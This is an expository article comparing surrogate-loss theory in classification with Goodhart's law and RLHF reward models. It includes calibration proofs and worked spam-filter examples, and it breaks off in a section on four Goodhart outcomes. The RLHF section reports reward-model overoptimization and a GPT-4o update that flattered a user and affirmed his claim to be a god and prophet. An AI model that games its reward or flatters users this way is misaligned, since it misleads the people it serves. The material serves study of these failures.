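# Surrogate losses and Goodhart's law: written targets, intended targets, and what can be proved about each

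## Two kinds of stand-in for what is wanted

In machine learning, a surrogate loss is a quantity that a developer minimizes because the quantity they care about is too hard to minimize directly. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it. Both concern stand-ins. A developer trains a system on a stand-in for what they want and hopes, or in some cases can prove, that success on the stand-in brings success on the thing wanted. Researchers disagree about whether surrogate losses and Goodhart failures are one problem or two. The answer affects how much chatbot developers can rely on the theorems about surrogate losses.

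The developer of a spam filter wants it to misfile as few messages as possible. That goal is easy to write as a formula, but the usual training methods cannot minimize the formula, so the developer minimizes a smoother one, the logistic loss. The developer of a chatbot wants helpful answers, but nobody has written a function that computes how helpful an answer is. The developer therefore collects people's judgments of sample answers, fits a second model to those judgments, and trains the chatbot to raise the second model's score. In both cases, training improves a number that only approximates what the developer wants. Anyone who has correctly labelled mail can count the filter's misfiled messages and compare the result with the logistic loss, but the chatbot's developer has no equivalent measure of helpfulness to compare with the second model's score.

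A target is the quantity people want to make large or small, whether or not anyone has written it down. An intention is what a person or developer wants a system to do, held in mind and only partly expressed. A proxy is any measure that a system optimizes in place of a target.

### Loss, risk and the spam filter

A loss function compares a prediction with the right answer and returns a number that is larger for worse mistakes. The expected loss, or risk, is the average loss over all the cases a system might receive, weighted by how likely each case is. Developers can't compute a spam filter's risk exactly because they don't have the mail it will receive in the future, so they compute the average loss on a collection of labelled messages and rely on later mail being similar.

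A spam filter gives each message x a score h(x) and files the message as spam when the score is above zero. If the label y is +1 for spam and −1 for ordinary mail, the product y·h(x), called the margin, is positive when the filter is right and negative when it is wrong. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The overview *Supervised Classification* (2017) calls it the obvious loss to choose because it is the one people are actually interested in.

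The 0-1 loss is hard to minimize because small changes to a model usually leave it unchanged. Gradient methods, which train nearly all modern models, calculate how small changes to the model's parameters affect the loss, then move the parameters in the direction that lowers it. Suppose a spam filter gives a spam message a score of −0.30 and wrongly lets it through. If a small adjustment raises the score to −0.29, the filter is still wrong and the loss is still 1, so the calculation does not show that the adjustment helped. Other search methods do not, in general, avoid the difficulty. Even for linear filters, which only add up weighted features of a message, finding the lowest error rate is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently in every case), and *Supervised Classification* adds that settling for an approximate solution does not necessarily help.

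The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−y·h(x))). On the same message, it falls from 0.854 to 0.849 when the score rises from −0.30 to −0.29, a change that a gradient method can use. At a confidently correct score of 3, it is 0.049. The loss is also convex (bowl-shaped), so for a linear filter, a downhill search cannot get stuck in a dip above the lowest point.

A surrogate loss is a loss that someone deliberately chooses to replace a precisely written target loss that is hard to minimize. Logistic loss divided by log 2, for example, is never smaller than the 0-1 loss, whatever the margin. If its average on the training messages is 0.05, the filter has misfiled at most 5% of them. This bound is useful when the average is small but nearly useless when it is 0.9, and it doesn't show whether the filter with the lowest logistic loss also makes the fewest errors. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006)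 addressed this harder question in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*. They proved a general relationship between the risk under a surrogate and the risk under the 0-1 loss, and used it to derive limits on the excess risk, which is how far a model's expected loss exceeds the lowest attainable. The surrogate-target gap is the difference between doing well on a surrogate loss and doing well on its written target.

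The theorems do not establish whether the error rate was the right target. The error rate counts losing an invoice and letting through an advertisement as equal mistakes, but most people would consider losing the invoice worse. The developer can write a new loss that gives more weight to the invoice, but how much more depends on what the developer wants, which is outside the scope of the theorems.

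### Reward models and the chatbot

With the chatbot, the difficulty starts earlier. OpenAI gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of an objective that people must check carefully, which is too slow and expensive to do at every training step. Its solution is to train a reward model, which learns from people's judgments to score outputs. Another model then learns to produce outputs that score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

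*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version that later work treats as standard. The team, at OpenAI, started from GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often did not do what its user asked. They hired 40 contractors as labelers.

1. The labelers wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The dataset for this step had about 13,000 prompts.
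2. The labelers ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The team trained a reward model to predict which answer a labeler would prefer.
3. The team used reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make high-scoring behaviour more likely, to raise the reward model's score on answers to about 31,000 prompts. This step used no new human labels.

The model being trained in the last step is called the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the actions are answers.

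Most reward models assume the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose between answers. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give an even chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the answer the labeler preferred and y⁻ is the other. This equals log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))), which is the spam filter's logistic loss with the difference in scores in place of the margin. So this stage of the chatbot's training uses an ordinary surrogate loss. The written target here is the share of pairs that the reward model puts in the wrong order, which anyone with the labels can count. The spam filter has no counterpart to the next stage, in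 which the policy is trained to maximize the fitted score.

At that stage developers usually add a brake. The policy maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, explains, a larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point and a smaller one gives it more freedom to chase reward. There is a good reason to hold it close. Most of the comparisons that Ouyang and colleagues collected were between answers from models that had not yet been through the last step, so the reward model had seen few answers of the kind that a heavily optimized policy writes.

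The recipe worked well by its developers' measure, the preferences of hired labelers. These labelers preferred the answers of the largest resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Labelers who had produced none of the training data showed about the same preference, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes. But Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and themselves, and they did not equate those preferences with human values in general.

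A reward model can therefore fail because its scores differ from labelers' judgments or because those judgments differ from what users need. Lambert gives a possible example of the second problem. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model extremely flattering, and when one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, it encouraged the idea. Lambert attributes such behaviour to preference data, which can give too much weight to sounding supportive and too little to accuracy. If that happened here, even a reward model that matched the labels perfectly would have favoured flattery.

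More training can also make the answers worse. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the answers, judged some other way, peaks and then declines. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, the decline typically began once reinforcement learning had moved the policy to a KL divergence of about 10 nats from its start (a nat is the unit when the logarithms are natural). Reaching the same divergence by selection alone would require drawing around 60,000 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Lambert points out that the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, even on new prompts, but the measure was never quite right. In overfitting, by contrast, a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. The Goodhart gap is the difference between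 doing well on a proxy and doing what people intended, especially as optimization increases.

Papers on RLHF use both "surrogate" and "proxy" for the learned reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) calls it a "surrogate reward function" in a passage about answers getting worse as that reward rises. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls it a proxy because nobody can access the "ground-truth reward function". Saying this assumes that such a function exists, which not everyone accepts.

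### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law began as a remark about monetary policy by the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply. They valued the money supply only as a stand-in, because it had moved steadily with national income, and so with inflation, and looked easier to manage. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart spoke at a conference in Sydney that July, and a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, identifies his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first reference to the law. He wrote that a statistical pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it as a means of control.

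The version most people know is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities, drawing on an earlier chapter by Keith Hoskin. By "target" she means the thing people aim at, which is called the proxy above. Her sentence applies to any measure, so it is far broader than Goodhart's, which was about a correlation in economic data that failed when a government relied on it.

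Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that later writers have stretched the law so far that its meaning may now be ambiguous. They define a Goodhart effect more narrowly, as occurring when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the optimizer's intended goal and its proxy to collapse. This definition describes a kind of event and is not a theorem. It does not specify how much optimization is too much, or whether the goal gets worse or only stops improving.

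### Two questions about any stand-in

Goodhart's own example has a target that can be written down, although such targets are usually associated with surrogate losses and vague ones with Goodhart's law. The central banks wanted to control inflation, which is a published number, so they could see when they had missed their target. They had observed a relationship but never proved it, and it failed.

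Stand-ins differ in two ways. The first is whether anyone has written the target precisely. The second is whether the stand-in is tied to the target by a proof, by a record of the two moving together, or only by a hope that they will. People often confuse these differences because the best-known cases differ in both ways, since logistic loss has a written target and a proof while reward models have neither. A medical surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure standing in for strokes in a drug trial, has a written target but only a record to tie it to that target. A unit-test reward, which rewards a coding model for passing automatic tests, is specified exactly, but its target, code that does what the user needs, is mostly unwritten.

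| Stand-in | Target | Is the target written? | What ties them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | Error rate | Yes | Proof, under stated conditions |
| Medical surrogate endpoint | A patient outcome, such as strokes | Yes | A record from earlier trials |
| Unit-test reward | Code that does what its user needs | In part | Hope, beyond the cases tested |
| Reward model | Helpful answers | No | A record near the starting model, hope further away |

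No example in the table has both an unwritten target and a proof, since a proof about two quantities needs a definition of both. There could still be a theorem that if the intention behaves like a function of a certain kind, and if people's judgments reflect it in a certain way, then a system that scores well will also do nearly as well as possible when measured by the intention. Its value would depend on whether anyone can defend those assumptions.

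There are four views on whether surrogate losses and reward models are the same kind of stand-in. On the one-phenomenon view, both are imperfect measures under optimization pressure, and a single account of how a measure diverges from its target covers them both. On the two-kinds view, only the gap between two written functions is a mathematical problem, and theorems about it give no assurance about the gap between a function and an intention. People who think the theory is extendable agree that the classical results don't cover reward models, but expect to cover them by adding assumptions about how human judgments arise. On the fourth view, people often have no fixed intention for a function to approximate, because what they want is unsettled, differs from person to person, or changes as they see what a system does.

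## What can be proved about a surrogate loss

The four views differ on how far the theorems on surrogate losses apply. The best known theorem covers problems like the spam filter, where there are two possible answers and the target is the error rate. It shows that a filter with close to the lowest possible surrogate risk also has close to the lowest possible error rate, and it gives an upper bound on the gap in error rate based on the gap in surrogate risk.

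### One message at a time

Let η(x) be the probability that message x is spam, P(y = +1 | x). It can lie strictly between 0 and 1, since one recipient may regard a newsletter as spam and another may want it. The rule with the fewest errors classifies x as spam when η(x) is above 1/2 and as ordinary mail when it is below. This is the Bayes rule, and its error rate is the Bayes risk, R*. On a message with η(x) = 0.7, the Bayes rule is wrong 30% of the time, and no rule that uses only the message can do better.

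A filter that puts this message on the wrong side is wrong with probability 0.7, which is 0.4 more than necessary. In general, this extra error is θ = |2η − 1|. When η is near 1/2, θ is near zero because either answer is about equally good. A filter h with error rate R(h) has an excess error of R(h) − R*, which equals the average of θ(x) over all mail, counting zero wherever h agrees with the Bayes rule.

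The surrogate can be analysed in the same way. Let φ(m) be its value at margin m, which for the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). The hinge loss, which an older family of classifiers called support vector machines minimizes, is max(0, 1 − m). The exponential loss, exp(−m), belongs to AdaBoost, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. If a filter gives a message the score s, the margin is s when the message is spam and −s when it is not. The expected surrogate loss on that message, its conditional risk, is therefore

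C_η(s) = η·φ(s) + (1 − η)·φ(−s).

For η = 0.7, the expected hinge loss is 1 − 0.4s for scores between −1 and 1, and it rises outside that range. Its minimum is 0.6, at s = 1. Scores of zero or below misfile the message, and the lowest expected loss among them is 1, at s = 0. Misfiling the message raises its expected hinge loss by at least 0.4 above the minimum.

Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if a penalty of this kind exists for every η other than 1/2. Let C*(η) be the lowest conditional risk at any score, and C⁻(η) the lowest at a score on the wrong side. Calibration means C⁻(η) is strictly greater than C*(η) for every such η. A convex loss is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at margin zero and its derivative there is negative. The hinge, exponential and logistic losses all meet this condition.

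A surrogate loss can be convex and always decreasing and still lead to the wrong classification. One example is φ(m) = exp(−2m) for margins of zero or below and exp(−m) for positive margins, which has a kink at zero. Because of the kink, the score with the lowest conditional risk is exactly 0 for any message whose probability η of being spam is between 1/3 and 2/3. A filter that minimizes this loss perfectly therefore gives a score of 0 to a message with a 60% chance of being spam and files it as ordinary mail. It is wrong about 60% of such messages, and more training data would not help.

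A surrogate loss can be calibrated without being convex. Bartlett and colleagues show this for the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(km), where k is a positive constant. Convexity makes the surrogate easier to minimize, while calibration ensures that minimizing it over all measurable functions also minimizes the classification error.

### From single messages to the error rate

The theorem combines these penalties into a statement about all mail. For each θ between 0 and 1, take a message with η = (1 + θ)/2 and compute C⁻(η) − C*(η). This is the smallest amount of extra surrogate loss that can accompany a mistake worth θ in error. Let ψ be the largest convex function that never exceeds this amount. (For a convex calibrated loss, the two are the same, and ψ(θ) = φ(0) − C*((1 + θ)/2).) Writing R_φ(h) for the filter's surrogate risk and R_φ* for the lowest surrogate risk of any function, Bartlett and colleagues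 proved that

ψ(R(h) − R*) ≤ R_φ(h) − R_φ*.

The inequality holds for every nonnegative loss, every probability distribution of mail and every measurable function h. Measurability is a technical condition that practically any programmable rule satisfies.

1. The excess error is an average over all mail, in which a message on the wrong side counts θ(x) and any other message counts zero.
2. Since ψ is convex, ψ of an average is at most the average of ψ, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Since ψ(0) = 0, the messages on the right side still count zero. So ψ(excess error) is at most the average of ψ(θ(x)) over the messages on the wrong side, again counting zero for the rest.
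3. On each message on the wrong side, the filter's conditional risk exceeds the minimum by at least C⁻ − C*, which is at least ψ(θ(x)).
4. On the other messages the conditional risk is at or above the minimum. Averaging over all mail therefore gives a total no larger than the excess surrogate risk.

If the loss is calibrated, ψ is positive whenever θ is, so driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess error to zero. This property is called Bayes consistency, and only calibrated losses have it. For any loss that is not calibrated, Bartlett and colleagues construct a distribution with a single kind of message on which the surrogate risk approaches its minimum but the error rate does not. They also show that ψ gives the best possible bound without assumptions about the mail, because for every θ some distribution and some filter come arbitrarily close to equality.

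Zhang (2004), in *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, had already proved an inequality of the same kind for convex losses whose penalty for a score of zero grows at least as fast as some power of |η − 1/2|. Bartlett and colleagues removed such conditions and found the best possible function. According to *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* by Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), Ingo Steinwart developed general tools in 2007 for deciding which losses are consistent with two or more classes.

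### How much the guarantee is worth

For the hinge loss, C*(η) is 2·min(η, 1 − η) and C⁻(η) is 1, so ψ(θ) = θ. For the exponential loss, C*(η) is 2√(η(1 − η)), so ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). For the logistic loss, Zhang gives the lowest conditional risk as −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), the entropy of the label in nats. Subtracting this from log 2, the loss at a score of zero, gives θ²/2 + θ⁴/12 plus further positive terms, so ψ(θ) is at least θ²/2.

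| Loss | ψ(θ) | Largest excess error if excess surrogate risk is 0.02 | Largest excess error if it is 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | about 0.2 | about 0.02 |
| Logistic | at least θ²/2 | about 0.2 | about 0.02 |

With the hinge loss, a filter whose surrogate risk is within 0.02 of the minimum makes at most two extra errors per hundred messages. With the other two losses, a filter equally close to the minimum could make up to about twenty, and cutting the excess surrogate risk a hundredfold lowers that bound only tenfold.

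The difference comes from how the losses curve near zero. When θ is small, moving the score from 0 to a small s in the right direction lowers the conditional risk by about θ·|φ′(0)|·s, but the curvature of the loss adds back about φ″(0)·s²/2. The best choice of s gives a net reduction of about θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)), which is θ²/2 for both the logistic and the exponential loss. The hinge loss is linear between −1 and 1, so the risk keeps falling in proportion to s until s reaches 1. Mao and colleagues proved that the square-root relationship holds for every convex loss of the margin that is twice continuously differentiable and, at zero, is decreasing and has positive curvature.

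Smooth losses are easier to minimize, but losses made of straight pieces have the better guarantee, and for years it seemed necessary to choose between them. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, avoid the choice with a loss that is a straight line for margins between −1 and 1 and joins smoothly onto a curve at each end. Its curvature at zero is zero, so the square-root result doesn't apply, and they prove that the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk. If the straight part runs from −τ to τ, the bound becomes the excess surrogate risk divided by τ, so it weakens as the straight part narrows. In their calculations, a width parameter of 0.00001 brought back the square-root behaviour of the logistic loss. When some labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, were deliberately corrupted, the new loss beat the usual logistic-type loss by 2.6% in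 accuracy.

The logistic loss can still be a good choice despite its larger number in the table. The losses are on different scales, so an excess of 0.02 in one may be harder to reach than in another. The table also gives the worst case over all possible mail, and real mail is often easier. Suppose every message is spam with probability 0.3 or 0.7. The best possible error rate is 30%, and the lowest possible logistic risk is 0.611. The simple bound, logistic risk divided by log 2, is then at least 88% even for the best possible filter, which makes it useless. The theorem guarantees that a filter with logistic risk within 0.0002 of the minimum has an error rate of at most 32%. This bound improves further if we use the fact that no message has η close to 1/2. Each message on the wrong side adds 0.4 to the error and at least 0.082 to the logistic loss, so the excess error is at most 4.9 times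 the excess logistic risk, and the same filter has an error rate of at most 30.1%. Bartlett and colleagues prove a general version of this improvement for mail in which evenly balanced messages are rare.

### Surrogates that fail the test

Some natural surrogates are not calibrated. Suppose the filter sorts mail into three folders and picks the one with the highest score. Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer's well-known extension of the hinge loss subtracts the highest score among the wrong folders from the right folder's score and applies the hinge loss to the result. With two folders, this works like the original hinge loss.

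With three folders, minimizing the surrogate loss can fail to pick the most likely one. Suppose a message belongs in the work folder with probability 0.4 and in each of the other two with probability 0.3. If all three scores are equal, the expected loss is 1. If the work folder leads by t, for t up to 1, the expected loss is 0.4(1 − t) + 0.6(1 + t), or 1 + 0.2t, so any lead for the correct choice increases the loss. This happens because the loss weighs the work folder's probability against the combined probability of the other two, and the work folder is the most likely without having a majority. With only two folders, the more likely one always has a majority.

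*On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) gives a geometric test for calibration with any number of classes and applies it to four ways of extending a two-class loss. The table shows which combinations of extension and two-class loss are consistent.

| How the two-class loss is extended | Hinge | Squared hinge | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the right class with its strongest rival (Crammer and Singer) | No | No | No |
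| Compare it with each rival and add up the losses (Weston and Watkins) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalize each rival's score, with all scores summing to zero (Lee, Lin and Wahba) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward only the right class's score, with all scores summing to zero | No | No | No |

All three losses are consistent in the two-class case, so a developer could not have guessed these answers from it. Smoothness does not guarantee consistency either, since the last row shows inconsistency even for the exponential loss. *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) goes beyond whether a loss is consistent and looks for numerical limits on the true risk with many classes.

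Changing the target can rule out a whole family of surrogates. Researchers who want image classifiers to resist tampering use the adversarial 0-1 loss, which counts an answer as wrong if some small change to the input would make it wrong. This target is defined as precisely as the error rate, so we can ask whether a surrogate for it works. Zhong (2025), in the New York University dissertation *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, shows that under mild assumptions about the models, the obvious surrogates (convex losses evaluated at the worst small change) cannot have a useful bound of this kind.

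### Models that cannot compute every function

Bartlett and colleagues isolated the error that comes from the surrogate itself by assuming that the filter could be any measurable function. Under this assumption, the score of one message places no limit on the score of another, so it is enough to study one message at a time. Real models are more restricted. In a linear filter, for example, raising the weight on the word "invoice" raises the score of every message that contains it.

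The inequality still holds for a linear filter, because a linear filter is a measurable function. But training can no longer bring the excess surrogate risk down to zero, because it can reduce only the part that comes from the gap between the trained filter and the best linear filter. The rest is the gap between the best linear filter and the best function of any kind. If that gap is 0.125 for the logistic loss, the inequality guarantees only that the excess error is at most about 0.5, which is also true of a coin toss.

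Consistency can be a poor guide to choosing a loss. In *Consistency versus Realizable H-Consistency for Multiclass Classification*, Long and Servedio (2013) generated ten-class data that a linear model could separate perfectly, then trained linear models on 10,000 examples with each of two losses. Over five repetitions, average test accuracy was 87.5% with a consistent loss that handles each class's score separately, and 94.4% with the inconsistent loss of Crammer and Singer. Their explanation is that minimizing the consistent loss requires fitting the probability of every class, which a linear model often can't do, while the inconsistent loss only requires the right class to score higher than the others by a margin.

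They also proved that the problem would remain with unlimited data. In their construction, eight points lie evenly spaced around a circle, each with its own class. Four of the points have probability 0.2 and the other four 0.05. Some linear model labels all eight correctly, but the linear model with the lowest expected value of the consistent loss mislabels all four rare points, for an error rate of 20%. On any data that a linear model can label perfectly, minimizing the Crammer–Singer loss reduces the error to zero. With linear models, the error rate can rise while the hinge loss falls. Advocates of the one-phenomenon view rely on this example.

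Researchers have responded by restating the guarantee for a particular class of models, H. Let R*(H) be the lowest error rate that models in H can approach, and R_φ*(H) the lowest surrogate risk. An H-consistency bound has the form

R(h) − R*(H) + M(H) ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R_φ*(H) + M_φ(H)),

for every model h in H and every distribution. The function Γ is nondecreasing and concave, and it does the work that the inverse of ψ does in the earlier theorem. The terms M(H) and M_φ(H) are minimizability gaps, one for each loss. To find a minimizability gap, take the lowest average loss that a single model in H can approach. Then subtract the average loss one would get by choosing the best model in H afresh for every message. The gap measures how much is lost because one model has to serve all the mail.

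To see how the gaps work, consider an extreme case in which H contains only filters that give every message the same score. Half the mail has η = 0.9 and the other half has η = 0.2. The best such filter calls everything spam and is wrong 45% of the time, whereas choosing separately for each message would give an error rate of 15%, so the gap for the error rate is 0.30. For the hinge loss, the corresponding figures are 0.9 and 0.3, a gap of 0.60. Since Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss here, the bound allows a filter with the lowest hinge risk in H to have an error rate 0.30 above the best in H. Such a filter actually has the best error rate in H, so the bound is loose in this case. But Mao and colleagues point out that the leftover terms are unavoidable in general, because reaching the lowest surrogate risk in a restricted class does not guarantee reaching the lowest error rate, as Long and Servedio's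 circle shows.

The benefit of the new form depends on the class H. If H can give any single message any score, as ordinary linear filters with unlimited weights can, the gap is the distance from the best model in H to the best function of any kind. The bound then only rearranges the terms of the earlier theorem, although this does separate what training can reduce from what it can't.

The H-consistency bound improves on the earlier theorem when the scores themselves are limited. Suppose every message has η = 0.7 and the developer's settings keep all scores between −0.1 and 0.1. The lowest hinge risk in the class is then 0.96, compared with 0.6 for unrestricted functions. The earlier theorem therefore cannot guarantee an excess error below 0.36, and even the worst possible filter has an excess error of only 0.4. Both minimizability gaps are zero, however, because a score of 0.1 is best for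 every message. The H-consistency bound therefore limits the excess error to ten times the excess hinge risk within the class, and that excess risk goes to zero as training succeeds. Zhong derives bounds that depend on the model's limits in this way for linear models and for neural networks with one hidden layer.

The newest results still include minimizability gaps. Mohri and Zhong's linear guarantee for their smooth loss is an H-consistency bound with a gap on each side. They contrast it with 2025 work by Cao and colleagues, which also obtained linear rates from smooth losses, but only for the class of all measurable functions. The gaps vanish for that class, and also when some model in H can achieve essentially no loss. Mao and colleagues consider the second case especially relevant to large neural networks. That case reasonably describes photographs whose labels nobody disputes, but not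 mail that recipients classify differently, because no model, however large, can predict a label that the message doesn't determine.

### What every such proof needs

All these results compare two averages, and the comparison needs four things.

- **A written target loss.** The proof starts by calculating how much each mistake adds to the target. A different target can change whether the surrogate is calibrated. If losing an invoice is ten times as bad as letting through an advertisement, the best rule files a message as spam only when η is above 10/11, and the ordinary logistic loss with a threshold of zero no longer leads to the best rule. Reward models meet this requirement while they are learning from labelled comparisons, though ranking has complications of its own.
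- **The target's lowest attainable value.** The theorems limit the distance from R* or R*(H), and a small distance from a bad optimum is still a bad result. Nobody has to know this value to prove the theorem, but the target has to be defined well enough for the value to exist.
- **One distribution of data for both losses.** Both risks are averages over the same mail. If spammers change their methods, the inequality holds for the new mail as well, but the surrogate risk on its right-hand side is now the risk on the new mail, which training did not reduce.
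- **A class of models.** The class determines which optimum the trained model is compared with and how large the minimizability gaps are. A proof for all measurable functions can give the wrong advice about which loss to use with a linear model.

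## The view that both gaps are one phenomenon

On the one-phenomenon view, a surrogate loss is one kind of proxy, and its failures are cases of Goodhart's law. In the blog post *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, Sohl-Dickstein (2022) bases the argument on the routine task of training an image classifier. A researcher wants high accuracy on a set of test images. Training on those images would be cheating, so the researcher trains on others, using cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to more than two classes, as the surrogate loss. Sohl-Dickstein calls this loss a "proxy objective" and the training images a "proxy dataset".

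At first, cross-entropy on the training images falls and test accuracy rises. Later, cross-entropy keeps falling but test accuracy stops improving, and with still more training, accuracy often gets worse. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law, and he thinks it occurs almost regardless of which goal, proxy or model the researcher picks. He sees the same effect when schools teach to standardized tests, or when a cash bonus for every published paper leads researchers to publish incorrect or trivial results.

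If all these failures are alike, remedies from machine learning might work elsewhere. Engineers penalize large parameters, add random noise during training, and stop when results on held-out data begin to worsen. Sohl-Dickstein suggests equivalents for society, such as charging a small amount for every email and holding exams at unannounced times. The KL penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting model is a remedy of the same kind.

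The decline does not always happen, however. Sohl-Dickstein fitted models with 4, 10 and 10,000 parameters to the same ten data points. The smallest model followed the points smoothly without passing through them all, and the largest passed through them all and was still smooth in between. Only the 10-parameter model varied wildly away from the data, because it had just enough freedom to hit every point. He concedes that making models much bigger works surprisingly well to prevent the decline, so "law" is a strong word for what he describes.

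His example also contains two gaps. Cross-entropy stands in for accuracy, and the training images stand in for the test images. Overfitting comes from the difference in images and can happen even when the researcher trains and tests with the same loss. To show that a surrogate loss alone can cause a Goodhart failure, we need an example with no difference between training and test data.

### A surrogate loss that fails on known data

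Suppose a spam filter gives each message the score h(x) = wx, where x is the number of links. Of all the mail the filter will ever receive, exactly 80% is spam with one link and 20% is ordinary newsletters with ten links, so there is no sampling error. If w is positive, the filter calls everything spam and its error rate is 20%. If w is negative, it calls everything ordinary mail and its error rate is 80%.

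For w between −0.1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

0.8(1 − w) + 0.2(1 + 10w) = 1 + 1.2w.

Training therefore pushes w down. The hinge loss falls from 1.012 at w = 0.01 to its minimum of 0.88 at w = −0.1, but the error rate jumps from 20% to 80% as w passes zero. Because the newsletters have ten times as many links, lowering w by 0.01 reduces the loss on each newsletter by 0.1 and raises the loss on each spam message by only 0.01, so the average loss falls even though spam is four times as common.

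In this example the error rate gets worse without improving first. A small change to the filter produces both stages. Suppose the developer adds a fixed constant of 0.1 to the score, so that h(x) = wx + 0.1, and training still adjusts only w.

| Score | w | Hinge loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| wx | 0.01 | 1.012 | 20% |
| wx | −0.1 (lowest hinge loss) | 0.88 | 80% |
| wx + 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.952 | 20% |
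| wx + 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.88 | 0% |
| wx + 0.1 | −0.11 (lowest hinge loss) | 0.808 | 80% |

With the constant, the filter becomes perfect, then ends up worse than it started as the hinge loss continues to fall. The target is exact, the data are complete, and the hinge loss is consistent over all measurable functions. A reader who saw only the last three rows, without their labels, could easily mistake them for results from a chatbot trained too long against a reward model.

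The failure comes from the restricted class of models, as in Long and Servedio's example. Bartlett and colleagues' inequality still holds, but it guarantees only that the first filter's error rate is at most 88%. If training could also adjust the constant, it could reach w = −2/9 with a constant of 11/9, which gives spam a score of 1 and newsletters −1, so both losses would be zero. Advocates of the one-phenomenon view can answer that every real model is restricted in some way, and that developers rarely know beforehand whether the restriction matters.

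### One equation for both gaps

Examples show that the two kinds of failure can look alike, but a single account needs a common description. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, propose

M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure that people optimize, G is the true goal, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. All three are functions of a candidate, which might be a research paper, a strategic plan or the weights of a neural network. M and G are both quantities to make large, so a loss enters with a minus sign. When the first spam filter moves from w = 0.01 to w = −0.1, M rises by 0.132. The goal falls by 0.6 in that step, and ξ rises by 0.732.

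El-Mhamdi and Hoang include ordinary supervised learning as a case, where G is expected performance on all future data, M is average performance on the training sample, and ξ is the sampling error. They regard overfitting as an instance of Goodhart's law, but admit that their analysis cannot yet predict when overfitting will happen.

The classical theorems also fit the equation. Let M be minus the excess hinge risk and G minus the excess error, both relative to the best possible function. Since excess error is at most excess hinge risk, G is never below M, so ξ is never positive. The best possible value of both M and G is zero, so as M approaches zero, G must too. For the first spam filter, however, M gets no higher than −0.88, so G can be −0.8. On this reading, a consistency proof shows that the discrepancy has a helpful shape, and a Goodhart failure occurs when it doesn't.

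In one simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, M and G are both written functions, yet the gap between them is severe. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. Both functions calculate the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds. They differ only in the rate of drift, which is too low in M. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the algorithm, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest M had a G of 986, while the highest G of any version was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present this as evidence about real recommendation systems, but it shows that the version with the highest M can be a very bad choice even when M and G are fairly well correlated.

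### Four outcomes of selecting harder

To study optimization without choosing a training method, these researchers imagine keeping only the candidates whose M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. What happens to the goal among the survivors? Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, distinguish four outcomes. (They write the discrepancy with both signs, but their theorems use M = G + ξ.)

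| Outcome | Correlation of M and G among survivors | Average goal among survivors |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

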